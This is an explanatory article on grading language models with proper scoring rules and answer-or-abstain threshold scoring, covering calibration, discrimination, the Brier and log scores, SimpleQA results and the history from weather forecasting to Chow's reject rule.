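# Proper scoring rules and answer-or-abstain threshold scoring for language models

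## What is graded: answers, confidence and abstention

Proper scoring rules and answer-or-abstain threshold scoring are two ways of grading a language model on questions it may not be able to answer. Both are meant to fix a problem with ordinary accuracy grading, which gives a model no reason to reply "I don't know". With a proper scoring rule, the model gives an answer and the probability that it is right, and the evaluator grades the probability. With threshold scoring, the model either answers or declines, and the evaluator deducts points for wrong answers based on how sure a model should be before it answers.

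### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Developers compare language models mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The usual score is accuracy: one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, "I don't know" included. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, worked out what follows from this, and the core of the argument fits in two lines. Let p be the chance that the model's guess is right. Then:

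- Guessing has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which is zero or more.
- Abstaining scores 0.

A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that abstaining is never among the best replies, whatever the model believes. They assume a finite list of possible replies, at least one of which the grader would mark right. The replies' chances of being right then add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has a chance above zero and beats abstaining. A model with no information about someone's birthday can still name a date and have a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining earns no points.

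The proof assumes only that answers score 1 or 0 and abstentions score 0, so it holds for any model. A more knowledgeable model has to guess on fewer questions, but its incentive to guess on those questions is the same.

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's 2025 models on it. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate but made more than three and a half times as many errors. When the researchers reran the questions with an added instruction never to abstain, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, at 21.8% against 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead of 4.6 points came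 from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

SimpleQA at least records abstentions separately, which most benchmarks don't. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations on four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench would probably give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 on its ten-point scale, below the 5 or 6 it gives a fair answer with some factual errors.

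### Graders, abstentions and coverage

Scoring requires a person, program or model, called the grader, to sort replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. SimpleQA's grader is a language model that compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with two of the grades.

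An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, also recognises partial abstention, where a reply contains both a statement that the model can't answer and a guess. One of the SimpleQA questions is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). A reply that tells the user to look it up online is graded as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds, with expressions of doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored is graded as incorrect, because under the grading instructions a hedge does not excuse a contradiction.

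Researchers can avoid most of this judgement by requiring exact wording for abstentions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) required models to abstain with exactly "IDK" and counted an empty or cut-off reply as an error. Mechanical rules are less reliable when models write freely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared graders on 240 randomly chosen replies from small open models. A language-model grader agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of them, while a program that matched answers against a list of aliases and looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence agreed on 83.8%. Kalai and colleagues cite findings that language-model graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. Both remedies start from the grader's marks, so these mistakes carry over.

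Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. In the first SimpleQA run, GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 36.8% and o4-mini 97.4%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5-mini got about 43% right and o4-mini about 21%, the reverse of their order by accuracy. This second figure is not enough on its own, because a model that answered one question it was sure of and declined the other 4,325 would score 100%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a more selective system can make fewer errors per answer but leaves more questions unanswered. Someone has to decide how many errors an extra right answer is worth, and grading by accuracy implicitly gives errors no penalty.

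### Stated confidence and the probability of being correct

An evaluator can also collect the model's stated confidence, written c, which is the probability the model gives that its own answer is correct. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, has a standard prompt that requires an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Wei and colleagues also measured confidence by asking a model the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. Stated confidence is easier to collect because it needs only one reply and no access to the model's internals.

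The probability of being correct, written p, is the true chance that the model's answer is right, given the information available to it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that the objective probability is 0 or 1, since a particular answer, such as "Wout Weghorst", is either right or wrong, but that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about which. Similarly, the suit of a face-down playing card is already fixed, but the right probability of hearts for someone who hasn't seen the card is still one in four.

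p can also be read as a frequency, the share of right answers among all the cases that are indistinguishable to the model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines it in roughly this way, as the chance of a right answer conditional on the model's internal representation of the question, its reasoning and its answer. The evaluator can't observe p directly and has to judge c by the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

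### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. Of all the answers a model gives at 75% confidence, three quarters should be right, just as it should rain on about 30% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Calibration has to be checked over many answers, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether a confidence of 75% was a good one.

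The common measure is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Zero is best. For a sense of a bad result, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% of *Humanity's Last Exam* right in early 2025 with a calibration error of 89% (on a root-mean-square version of the measure), so it was attaching very high confidence to answers that were nearly all wrong.

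A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80 out of 100 questions right. All its answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the share right are both 0.80, so the calibration error is zero. But a user can't tell from the confidence which answers to double-check, because it is the same for the 20 wrong answers as for the 80 right ones.

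This model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The 80% model has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs, all of them ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for confidences drawn at random.

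A model can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If half its answers are wrong, and it assigns 0.99 confidence to the right ones and 0.98 to the wrong ones, its AUROC is 1 but its calibration is terrible. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither property implies the other, and criticises earlier work on language models for testing mainly discrimination.

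The 80% model is only slightly exaggerated. When Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small open models, fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at a few high values even among wrong answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% across its question sets. It found a strong positive relation between confidence and accuracy, so the stated confidence carried some information, but it varied too little between easy and hard tasks.

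Neither property depends much on how often a model is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% confidence and have a calibration error of zero. A model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the largest possible calibration error.

### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated confidence and the outcome into a score. Write it S(c, y), where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let lower scores be better, as with a penalty. The rule is proper if no stated confidence has a better expected score than the true probability. Formally, for every p and every c between 0 and 1,

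p × S(p, 1) + (1 − p) × S(p, 0) ≤ p × S(c, 1) + (1 − p) × S(c, 0).

The left side is the expected penalty for giving the true probability p, and the right side is the expected penalty for giving a number c. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when c = p, so giving any other number raises the expected penalty.

Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the confidence and the outcome, and the true probability is 0.8. Stating 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.2 when the answer is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, for an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Stating 1.0 gives no penalty when the answer is right and a penalty of 1 when it is wrong, for an expected penalty of 0.20. The rule is improper because overstating confidence lowers the expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules,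 Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same defect in the linear score, which they grant has intuitive appeal. It rewards a forecaster with the probability placed on what happened.

The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. The penalty is 0 if the outcome the forecaster gave more than half the probability occurs, and 1 if the other occurs. If the forecaster believes an outcome has probability 0.8, reporting any confidence above 0.5 in it has the same expected penalty of 0.2. Reporting 0.99 is no worse than reporting 0.8, so the evaluator can't count on getting the 0.8.

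According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier became the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The Brier score (the squared difference between confidence and outcome) and the log score (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) are both strictly proper. Sign conventions vary in the literature. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, while Waghmare and Ziegel and most recent authors treat them as penalties. Switching conventions does not change the incentive, nor does multiplying a rule by a positive constant or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome.

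A strictly proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best one for a model to report, but it does not provide the model with that probability. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives the same warning about the answer-or-abstain rule.

### Five answers

A small example makes the scores easier to compare. A model answers five questions and gives a confidence with each answer:

| Question | Stated confidence | Grade |
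| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | right |
| 2 | 0.80 | right |
| 3 | 0.60 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.30 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.10 | wrong |

Accuracy is 2 out of 5, and it would be the same if the column of confidences were reversed, so that the model was nearly certain of its worst answer.

The confidences here separate right answers from wrong ones well. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right one has the higher confidence in all six, so the AUROC is 1. Calibration is harder to judge. The average confidence is 0.55 and the share of right answers is 0.40, which suggests overconfidence, but five answers are far too few to tell. One more right answer would have raised the share to 0.60, above the average confidence.

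If the model had replied "I don't know" to questions 4 and 5, its accuracy would still have been 2 out of 5, its coverage would have fallen from 100% to 60%, and the user would have received two fewer false answers. But if the model's confidences matched the true probabilities, the two guesses had an expected score of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 points before grading, so guessing was the right choice under accuracy grading.

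## The case for grading stated probabilities

Accuracy doesn't take the confidence column in the five-answer example into account. Supporters of proper scoring rules want evaluators to grade those probabilities. They argue that a stated probability helps everyone who reads the answer, whatever they plan to do with it, and that under these rules a model does best by reporting its confidence truthfully.

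### One number for every reader

Suppose a model answers a question about a drug dose with a stated confidence of 0.85. A student revising for an exam might accept the answer, while a nurse would look it up. Neither has to tell the model in advance how harmful a mistake would be. Without the stated confidence, the nurse would have had no warning that the answer might be wrong. If the model had abstained, the student would have had no answer to use.

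The statistician Leonard Savage argued for probabilities on similar grounds in a 1971 article on how to elicit them from people. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, quotes and discusses much of its last section, on practical applications. Savage wanted doctors, geologists and weather forecasters to give probabilities, because "Yes, No, or Maybe" was not enough, and wanted everyone else to learn to use them. In one example, an official must choose a television weather forecaster for a city whose viewers include anglers and people painting barns. Savage wrote that relatively little was known about how people used public forecasts. The barn painter and the angler can still both use a 30% chance of rain, because each knows how bad getting wet would be.

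*Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, a 1974 RAND Corporation report by Shuford and Brown, makes a related argument about exams. When a student ticks one of three answers, the teacher learns only that no other answer seemed more likely to the student, who may have been certain or may have picked at random. Shuford and Brown compare this restricted choice to a filter between student and teacher. Allowing abstentions helps a little, because the teacher also learns whether the student was sure enough to answer, but a student who is 55% sure and one who is 99% sure may still tick the same box.

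### Why the true probability is the best reply

A model's probabilities are only useful if it has a reason to give accurate ones. At stated confidence c, the Brier penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected penalty of

E(c) = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c².

Differentiating with respect to c gives

E′(c) = −2p(1 − c) + 2(1 − p)c = 2(c − p).

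The slope is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above it. The expected penalty therefore has a single minimum, at c = p, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Rearranging E(c) also gives the cost of misreporting:

E(c) = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

If the model reports the true probability p that its answer is right, its expected penalty is p(1 − p). Reporting a different probability c adds (c − p)². For example, if the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and the model states 0.9, its average penalty rises by 0.09.

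For the log score, the expected penalty and its derivative are

E(c) = −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

E′(c) = −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (c − p) / (c(1 − c)).

The denominator is positive for any c strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope again changes from negative to positive at c = p. Misreporting now increases the expected loss by p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the same example, stating 0.9 instead of 0.6 increases the expected loss by 0.31.

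Both derivations assume that the goal is to maximize the expected score. Savage noted that a student competing for a single prize wants the best chance of coming first, which can call for different answers. Similarly, on a leaderboard where only first place matters, the developer of a weaker model might do better with exaggerated confidences, which lower the expected score but raise the chance of an exceptionally high one. Savage thought such distortions were probably not severe in tests with many questions.

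### Scoring the five answers

Here are the penalties for the five answers, using natural logarithms:

| Question | Stated confidence | Grade | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.80 | right | 0.0400 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.3600 | 0.916 |
| 4 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.0900 | 0.357 |
| 5 | 0.10 | wrong | 0.0100 | 0.105 |
| Total | | | 0.5025 | 1.653 |
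| Mean | | | 0.1005 | 0.331 |

Question 3 accounts for 72% of the total Brier penalty and 55% of the total log penalty, because it has the only wrong answer that the model rated more than 50% likely to be right. The answer to question 5 was also wrong, but it adds very little to either total because the model gave it only a 10% chance.

Reversing the column of confidences raises the mean Brier score from 0.1005 to 0.6405 and the mean log score from 0.331 to 1.806. A model that stated 0.5 every time would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693.

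### What the Brier score is made of

A mean Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions. To separate them, put all answers with the same stated confidence into a group. Let group k have n_k answers, a stated confidence of c_k and a share r_k of right answers, and let r be the share right among all N answers. Then

mean Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − r_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(r_k − r)² + r(1 − r).

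The first sum is the calibration part, which is zero if every group is right as often as the model stated. The second is the discrimination part. It is subtracted because it is good for the groups to differ in how often they are right. The last term is the difficulty part, the score of someone who knew only the model's overall accuracy. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, introduced a three-part split with the names reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

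Take two models that give the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Model A states 0.95 for every answer and model B states 0.60 for every answer. Neither has any discrimination, since each puts all its answers into one group, and the difficulty part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both. Their scores are:

- Model A: (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.16 = 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1825
- Model B: (0.60 − 0.80)² + 0.16 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.200

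Model A is overconfident by 0.15 and model B is underconfident by 0.20, so model A has the better Brier score. Adding up the penalties directly gives the same result. Model A's 80 right answers each receive a penalty of 0.0025 and its 20 wrong answers each receive 0.9025, for a total of 18.25 over 100 questions.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration and discrimination parts are differences between Brier scores. If an evaluator corrects model A's confidences to 0.80, its score falls from 0.1825 to 0.16, and the difference of 0.0225 is the calibration part. The discrimination part is zero because always stating the overall accuracy, which is also 0.80, gives the same score of 0.16.

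A model can score below 0.16 on these answers only if it distinguishes some that are more likely to be right from others that are less likely. Suppose a third model states 0.90 for 80 of them, of which 72 are right, and 0.40 for the other 20, of which 8 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its discrimination part is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. Its Brier score is therefore 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

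The term "difficulty" fits weather forecasting better than it fits language models. A forecaster can't change how often it rains, but a model's own answers determine r. The difficulty part is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are wrong, so a model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. An evaluator who reports a Brier score should therefore also report accuracy.

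### Why calibration error is not a proper score

Expected calibration error does not measure discrimination. It is zero both for the third model, whose Brier score is 0.12, and for a model that states 0.80 every time, whose Brier score is 0.16.

Calibration error can also reward misreporting. Suppose a model answers two questions with probabilities of being correct of 0.9 and 0.4. If it states those numbers, each answer falls in its own bin. The expected gap between stated probability and accuracy is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in one bin and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 in the other, for an average of 0.33. If it states 0.5 for both, the answers share a bin. The gap is then zero when exactly one answer is right, which has a 58% chance, and 0.5 otherwise, so the expected calibration error falls to 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, favours the true probabilities: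 it is 0.165 for them and 0.25 for stating 0.5 twice. With thousands of answers, pooling loses most of its advantage in calibration error, but stating the true probabilities still only ties with stating one well-chosen number for every answer.

Results from Damani and colleagues show that confidence estimates can have low calibration error and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right. The probe had a calibration error of 0.10, far better than the 0.37 of the model's own stated confidence. But its AUROC was 0.55, close to chance, and its Brier score was 0.24. The model was right 63% of the time, so stating 0.63 for every answer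 would have given a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, slightly better than the probe's.

Another method averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. It had the highest AUROC, 0.72, but its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.36. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have overrated this method, just as one who looked only at calibration error would have overrated the probe.

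### Brier or log

The same reply is best under both rules, so the choice between them wouldn't matter for a model that always reported its true probabilities. Savage made the same point about an ideal respondent, who gives the same answer under every proper scoring rule. The choice matters because real respondents make mistakes, and the two rules penalize those mistakes differently.

The biggest difference is for wrong answers given with high confidence:

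| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score can't exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes between 99% and 99.9% confidence in a wrong answer, whereas the log score grows without limit as that confidence approaches 100%. The same is true when confidence in a right answer approaches 0.

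This difference reverses the models' order, putting model B (mean log score 0.592) ahead of model A (0.640). *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split into parts for calibration and discrimination, as the Brier score does. For the log score, the difficulty part is 0.500 for both models, and the calibration part is 0.140 for model A and 0.092 for model B. Model A is closer to the truth, but it errs toward certainty, where the log score penalizes errors more heavily.

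In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the expected loss from misreporting confidence the miscalibration penalty. Under the Brier score, this penalty depends only on the distance between the stated confidence c and the probability p that the answer is correct, so it is the same for overconfidence and underconfidence of equal size.

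That symmetry is a weakness where rare errors matter. If a model states 99.9% confidence but is right only 99% of the time, it makes ten times as many errors as a user would expect. Compared with stating 99%, this makes its expected Brier score less than 1% worse and its expected log score 25% worse.

The log score has a drawback: one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average infinite, however good the other answers were. Savage had heard people call this an overwhelming objection, and he suggested an approximate version that doesn't allow probabilities below about 0.001. Shuford and Brown set the limit at 0.01 and accepted some loss of accuracy in measuring very small probabilities. On their 100-point scale, a student choosing between two answers could gain about 15 points or lose about 85, and a student who knew nothing but claimed certainty would lose 35 on average.

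Grading mistakes also distort a language model's log score more than its Brier score. If a grader marks a correct answer wrong when the model gave it 99.9% confidence, the log total rises by 6.9 and the Brier total by about 1. The Brier score is therefore the safer default for ordinary question answering. The log score is better for tasks where the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters and the grades are reliable, as long as the evaluator states the cut-off.

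### From weather forecasts to language models

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to solve a problem at the US Weather Bureau. Arbitrary grading rules tempted forecasters to "play the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. Brier's score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the Brier score used here. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42.

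Brier also wrote that calibration, a good match between forecast and observed frequencies, does not show how useful forecasts are, because the most useful ones are generally those near 0 or 1. His colleagues tried the score on experimental rain forecasts for six-hour periods. He attributed much of their early criticism to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

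The log score came soon afterwards. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and say that Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968.

Proper scoring rules were next applied to exams. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) describes scoring systems under which students at any level of knowledge maximise their expected score if and only if they report the probabilities they actually believe. It gives a method for generating practically unlimited numbers of these systems. It also covers questions where students supply their own answers, which is closer to how people use language models than multiple choice is.

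Earlier "confidence testing" let students spread 100 points over the possible answers and scored them by the points they had put on the right one. Shuford and Brown showed that the best strategy was to put all 100 on the most likely answer, so the teacher learned no more than an ordinary test would show. One RAND employee who tried their log-scored version thought it closer to everyday life, where people lose credibility for being emphatically wrong. Some decision analysis courses have also graded exams with strictly proper scoring rules, according to *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*.

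Waghmare and Ziegel recount that proper scoring rules became a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s. In 1956 McCarthy described all the proper rules for a finite set of outcomes, and in 1971 Savage developed the theory. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 review extended the result to much more general forecasts.

For right-or-wrong outcomes, the result can be shown on a graph of expected penalty against the true probability p. Under the Brier score, a model that reports p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which forms an arch that is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. The expected penalty for a model that always states c is a straight line that touches the arch at p = c. Because the arch curves downwards, the line lies above it everywhere else, so misreporting always increases the expected penalty. Any other curve that bends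 downwards throughout also gives a strictly proper rule, and the log score comes from a slightly different arch.

Researchers now apply these rules to language models. In 2025, Damani and colleagues reported Brier scores for question sets that included SimpleQA, graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. In 2026, Tan and colleagues compared rewards built from the Brier and log scores. They list forecasting future events among the uses of stated confidence. This use is the closest to what Brier had in mind, because a useful forecast is itself a probability. *Humanity's Last Exam* also collects confidences, but it reports calibration error instead of a proper score.

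### Reading a Brier score as a cost

Critics object that a mean Brier score is hard to interpret. A hospital told that model A scored 0.1825 still doesn't know how many mistakes to expect or how serious they will be. Accuracy and a fixed penalty for each wrong answer are easier to understand.

Comparing scores with a baseline makes them somewhat easier to interpret. Gneiting and Raftery describe skill scores, which are 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a reference forecast. If the reference forecast is always 0.80, the skill scores are −0.14 for model A, −0.25 for model B and 0.25 for the third model. The confidences of models A and B are therefore worse than a constant 0.80, which isn't obvious from their raw scores. But skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Murphy showed that, for the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the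 number of independent forecasts grows. A skill score is therefore better for presenting results on a large benchmark than for rewarding a model. Even raw scores are directly comparable only when the models answered the same questions.

Savage replied that a proper score already measures a loss. In his example, an oil company gives its geologist a small share of all profits and losses, and promises to base its drilling decisions on the geologist's probabilities. The geologist then earns the most, on average, by reporting those probabilities truthfully. Savage pointed out that every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a share in some real or imaginary business. For the Brier score, the business faces decisions with many different stakes and gives them equal weight. The hospital probably has different stakes, so 0.1825 measures that business's loss rather than the hospital's.

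The hospital can still calculate its own losses if the evaluator publishes the confidence and grade for each answer. Savage suggested a rough rule for choosing between experts with a long enough record: hire the one whose past opinions would have earned the most if applied to your own affairs. He added that this works whichever scoring rule, if any, was used to elicit the opinions. An evaluator can therefore use the Brier score to encourage accurate probabilities and let users judge the models by their own losses.

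## The case for grading the decision to answer or abstain

Few people who ask a language model a question will weigh its confidence in each possible answer against their own losses, as the hospital could. Most will read the reply and either act on it or not. Supporters of threshold scoring therefore want to grade what the user sees, which is either an answer or an abstention. They would deduct enough for wrong answers that a model scores higher by abstaining when it is unsure.

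OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) ranks right answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors. Proper scoring rules don't enforce that order. Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday but names a date anyway, with a stated confidence of 0.3%. If the date is wrong, the Brier penalty is only 0.000009, where zero is perfect, but the user now has a false birthday. Kalai and colleagues criticize calibration error on similar grounds and argue that withholding such answers may often be better, particularly when users disregard low-confidence warnings.

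### From a penalty to a threshold

Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, so that higher scores are better. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that value the threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), and putting this back into the expected score gives

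expected score of answering = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The result is positive when p is above t, zero when p equals t and negative when p is below t. An evaluator can therefore choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering when p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 |

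The penalty is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. With t = 0 the rule is ordinary accuracy grading. The penalty climbs steeply near certainty, reaching 99 at a threshold of 0.99. (One early description of the rule pairs the 0.75 threshold with a penalty of 2, but that penalty belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

This scoring is meant to produce what Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, calls "behavioral calibration" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model with this property replies "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below the target, which can change with the context.

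### Three scales for the same rule

Evaluators write the threshold score in at least three ways:

| Scale | Right | Abstain | Wrong | At t = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) | 1, 0, −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Divided between the two | 1 − t | 0 | −t | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |

Subtracting t from every score in the second row gives the third row, and dividing the third row by 1 − t gives the first. Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score, so all three scales give a model the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues prefer to describe the rule as credit for abstaining because people find that description easier to follow. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, it is fairly obvious that one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

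The scale matters when an evaluator averages results from several thresholds. A wrong answer at t = 0.9 loses 9 points on the first scale and 0.9 on the third, so on the first scale a few errors at the highest threshold can dominate the average.

### The five answers again

Suppose the model from the five-answer example acts on its stated confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and answers only the questions where its confidence is above the threshold. The first two answers are right and the other three are wrong. On the scale with a penalty for errors, it scores:

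| Threshold | Questions answered | Score | Score for answering all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 0.75 | 1 and 2 | 1 + 1 = +2 | 2 − 9 = −7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | +1 | 2 − 27 = −25 |

The model scores highest with a threshold of 0.75, where it declines question 3 and answers question 2. At 0.9 it also declines question 2, which it would have answered correctly, so it scores one point less.

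Accuracy grading gives the model 2 points for answering everything. The model would score higher at any of these thresholds by answering selectively, and the benefit grows from 2 points at 0.5 to 26 at 0.9. It loses no points on questions 4 and 5, because a user who never sees the wrong answers can't be misled by them. The Brier score gave the model penalties of 0.09 and 0.01 for those questions.

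### Proper, but not strictly proper

The threshold score can also grade a stated confidence c, if the evaluator counts any c above t as a decision to answer and any other c as an abstention. The score is then proper, because reporting the true probability p always puts the model on the right side of the threshold. But it is not strictly proper, because every other number on that side has the same expected score. At t = 0.75, a model whose answer has a 0.8 chance of being right can report 0.76, 0.80 or 0.99, and its expected score is 0.2 in each case. The threshold score therefore resembles the zero-one score, with the threshold at t instead of 0.5.

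In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) study classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, with an option to decline. They point out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference to the decision whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. They treat this as an opportunity, though a supporter of the Brier score would call it a loss of information. They cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with limited information should not solve a more general problem as a step towards solving a specific one. The more general problem here is estimating the exact probability, which neural networks can be bad at. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that a set of simpler classifiers, each of which only determines whether one category's probability is above the threshold,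 is enough to make the best decision every time.

The threshold score also penalizes near misses only lightly. Choosing wrongly between answering and abstaining loses |p − t|/(1 − t) points on average, where p is the chance of being right and t is the threshold. At t = 0.75, answering with a 0.70 chance of being right scores an average of 0.2 points less than abstaining, while answering with a 0.15 chance scores 2.4 points less. A model can do well without precise confidence, as long as it rarely makes the wrong choice when p is far from t.

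### Chow's reject rule

Engineers worked out this rule decades before language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal way for a pattern recognition system to decide when to reject an input instead of classifying it. In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' formulation, the penalty is 0 for a correct classification, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount d, between 0 and 1, for a rejection. The system should reject an input whenever its most likely category has a probability of 1 − d or less.

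The threshold is therefore t = 1 − d, and the costs of a correct answer, an abstention and an error are 0, 1 − t and 1. Subtracting each cost from 1 gives scores of 1, t and 0, which is the scale with credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues cite Chow as a source for error penalties and don't present the penalty itself as new.

Chow also found that a designer can calculate the error rate of the optimum system from its rejections alone. As the threshold rises past 0.8, for instance, the system starts rejecting inputs that it had a 0.8 chance of getting right, so it would have got one in five of them wrong. Adding up these contributions over all thresholds gives the error rate. The calculation requires true probabilities, which a real system has to estimate.

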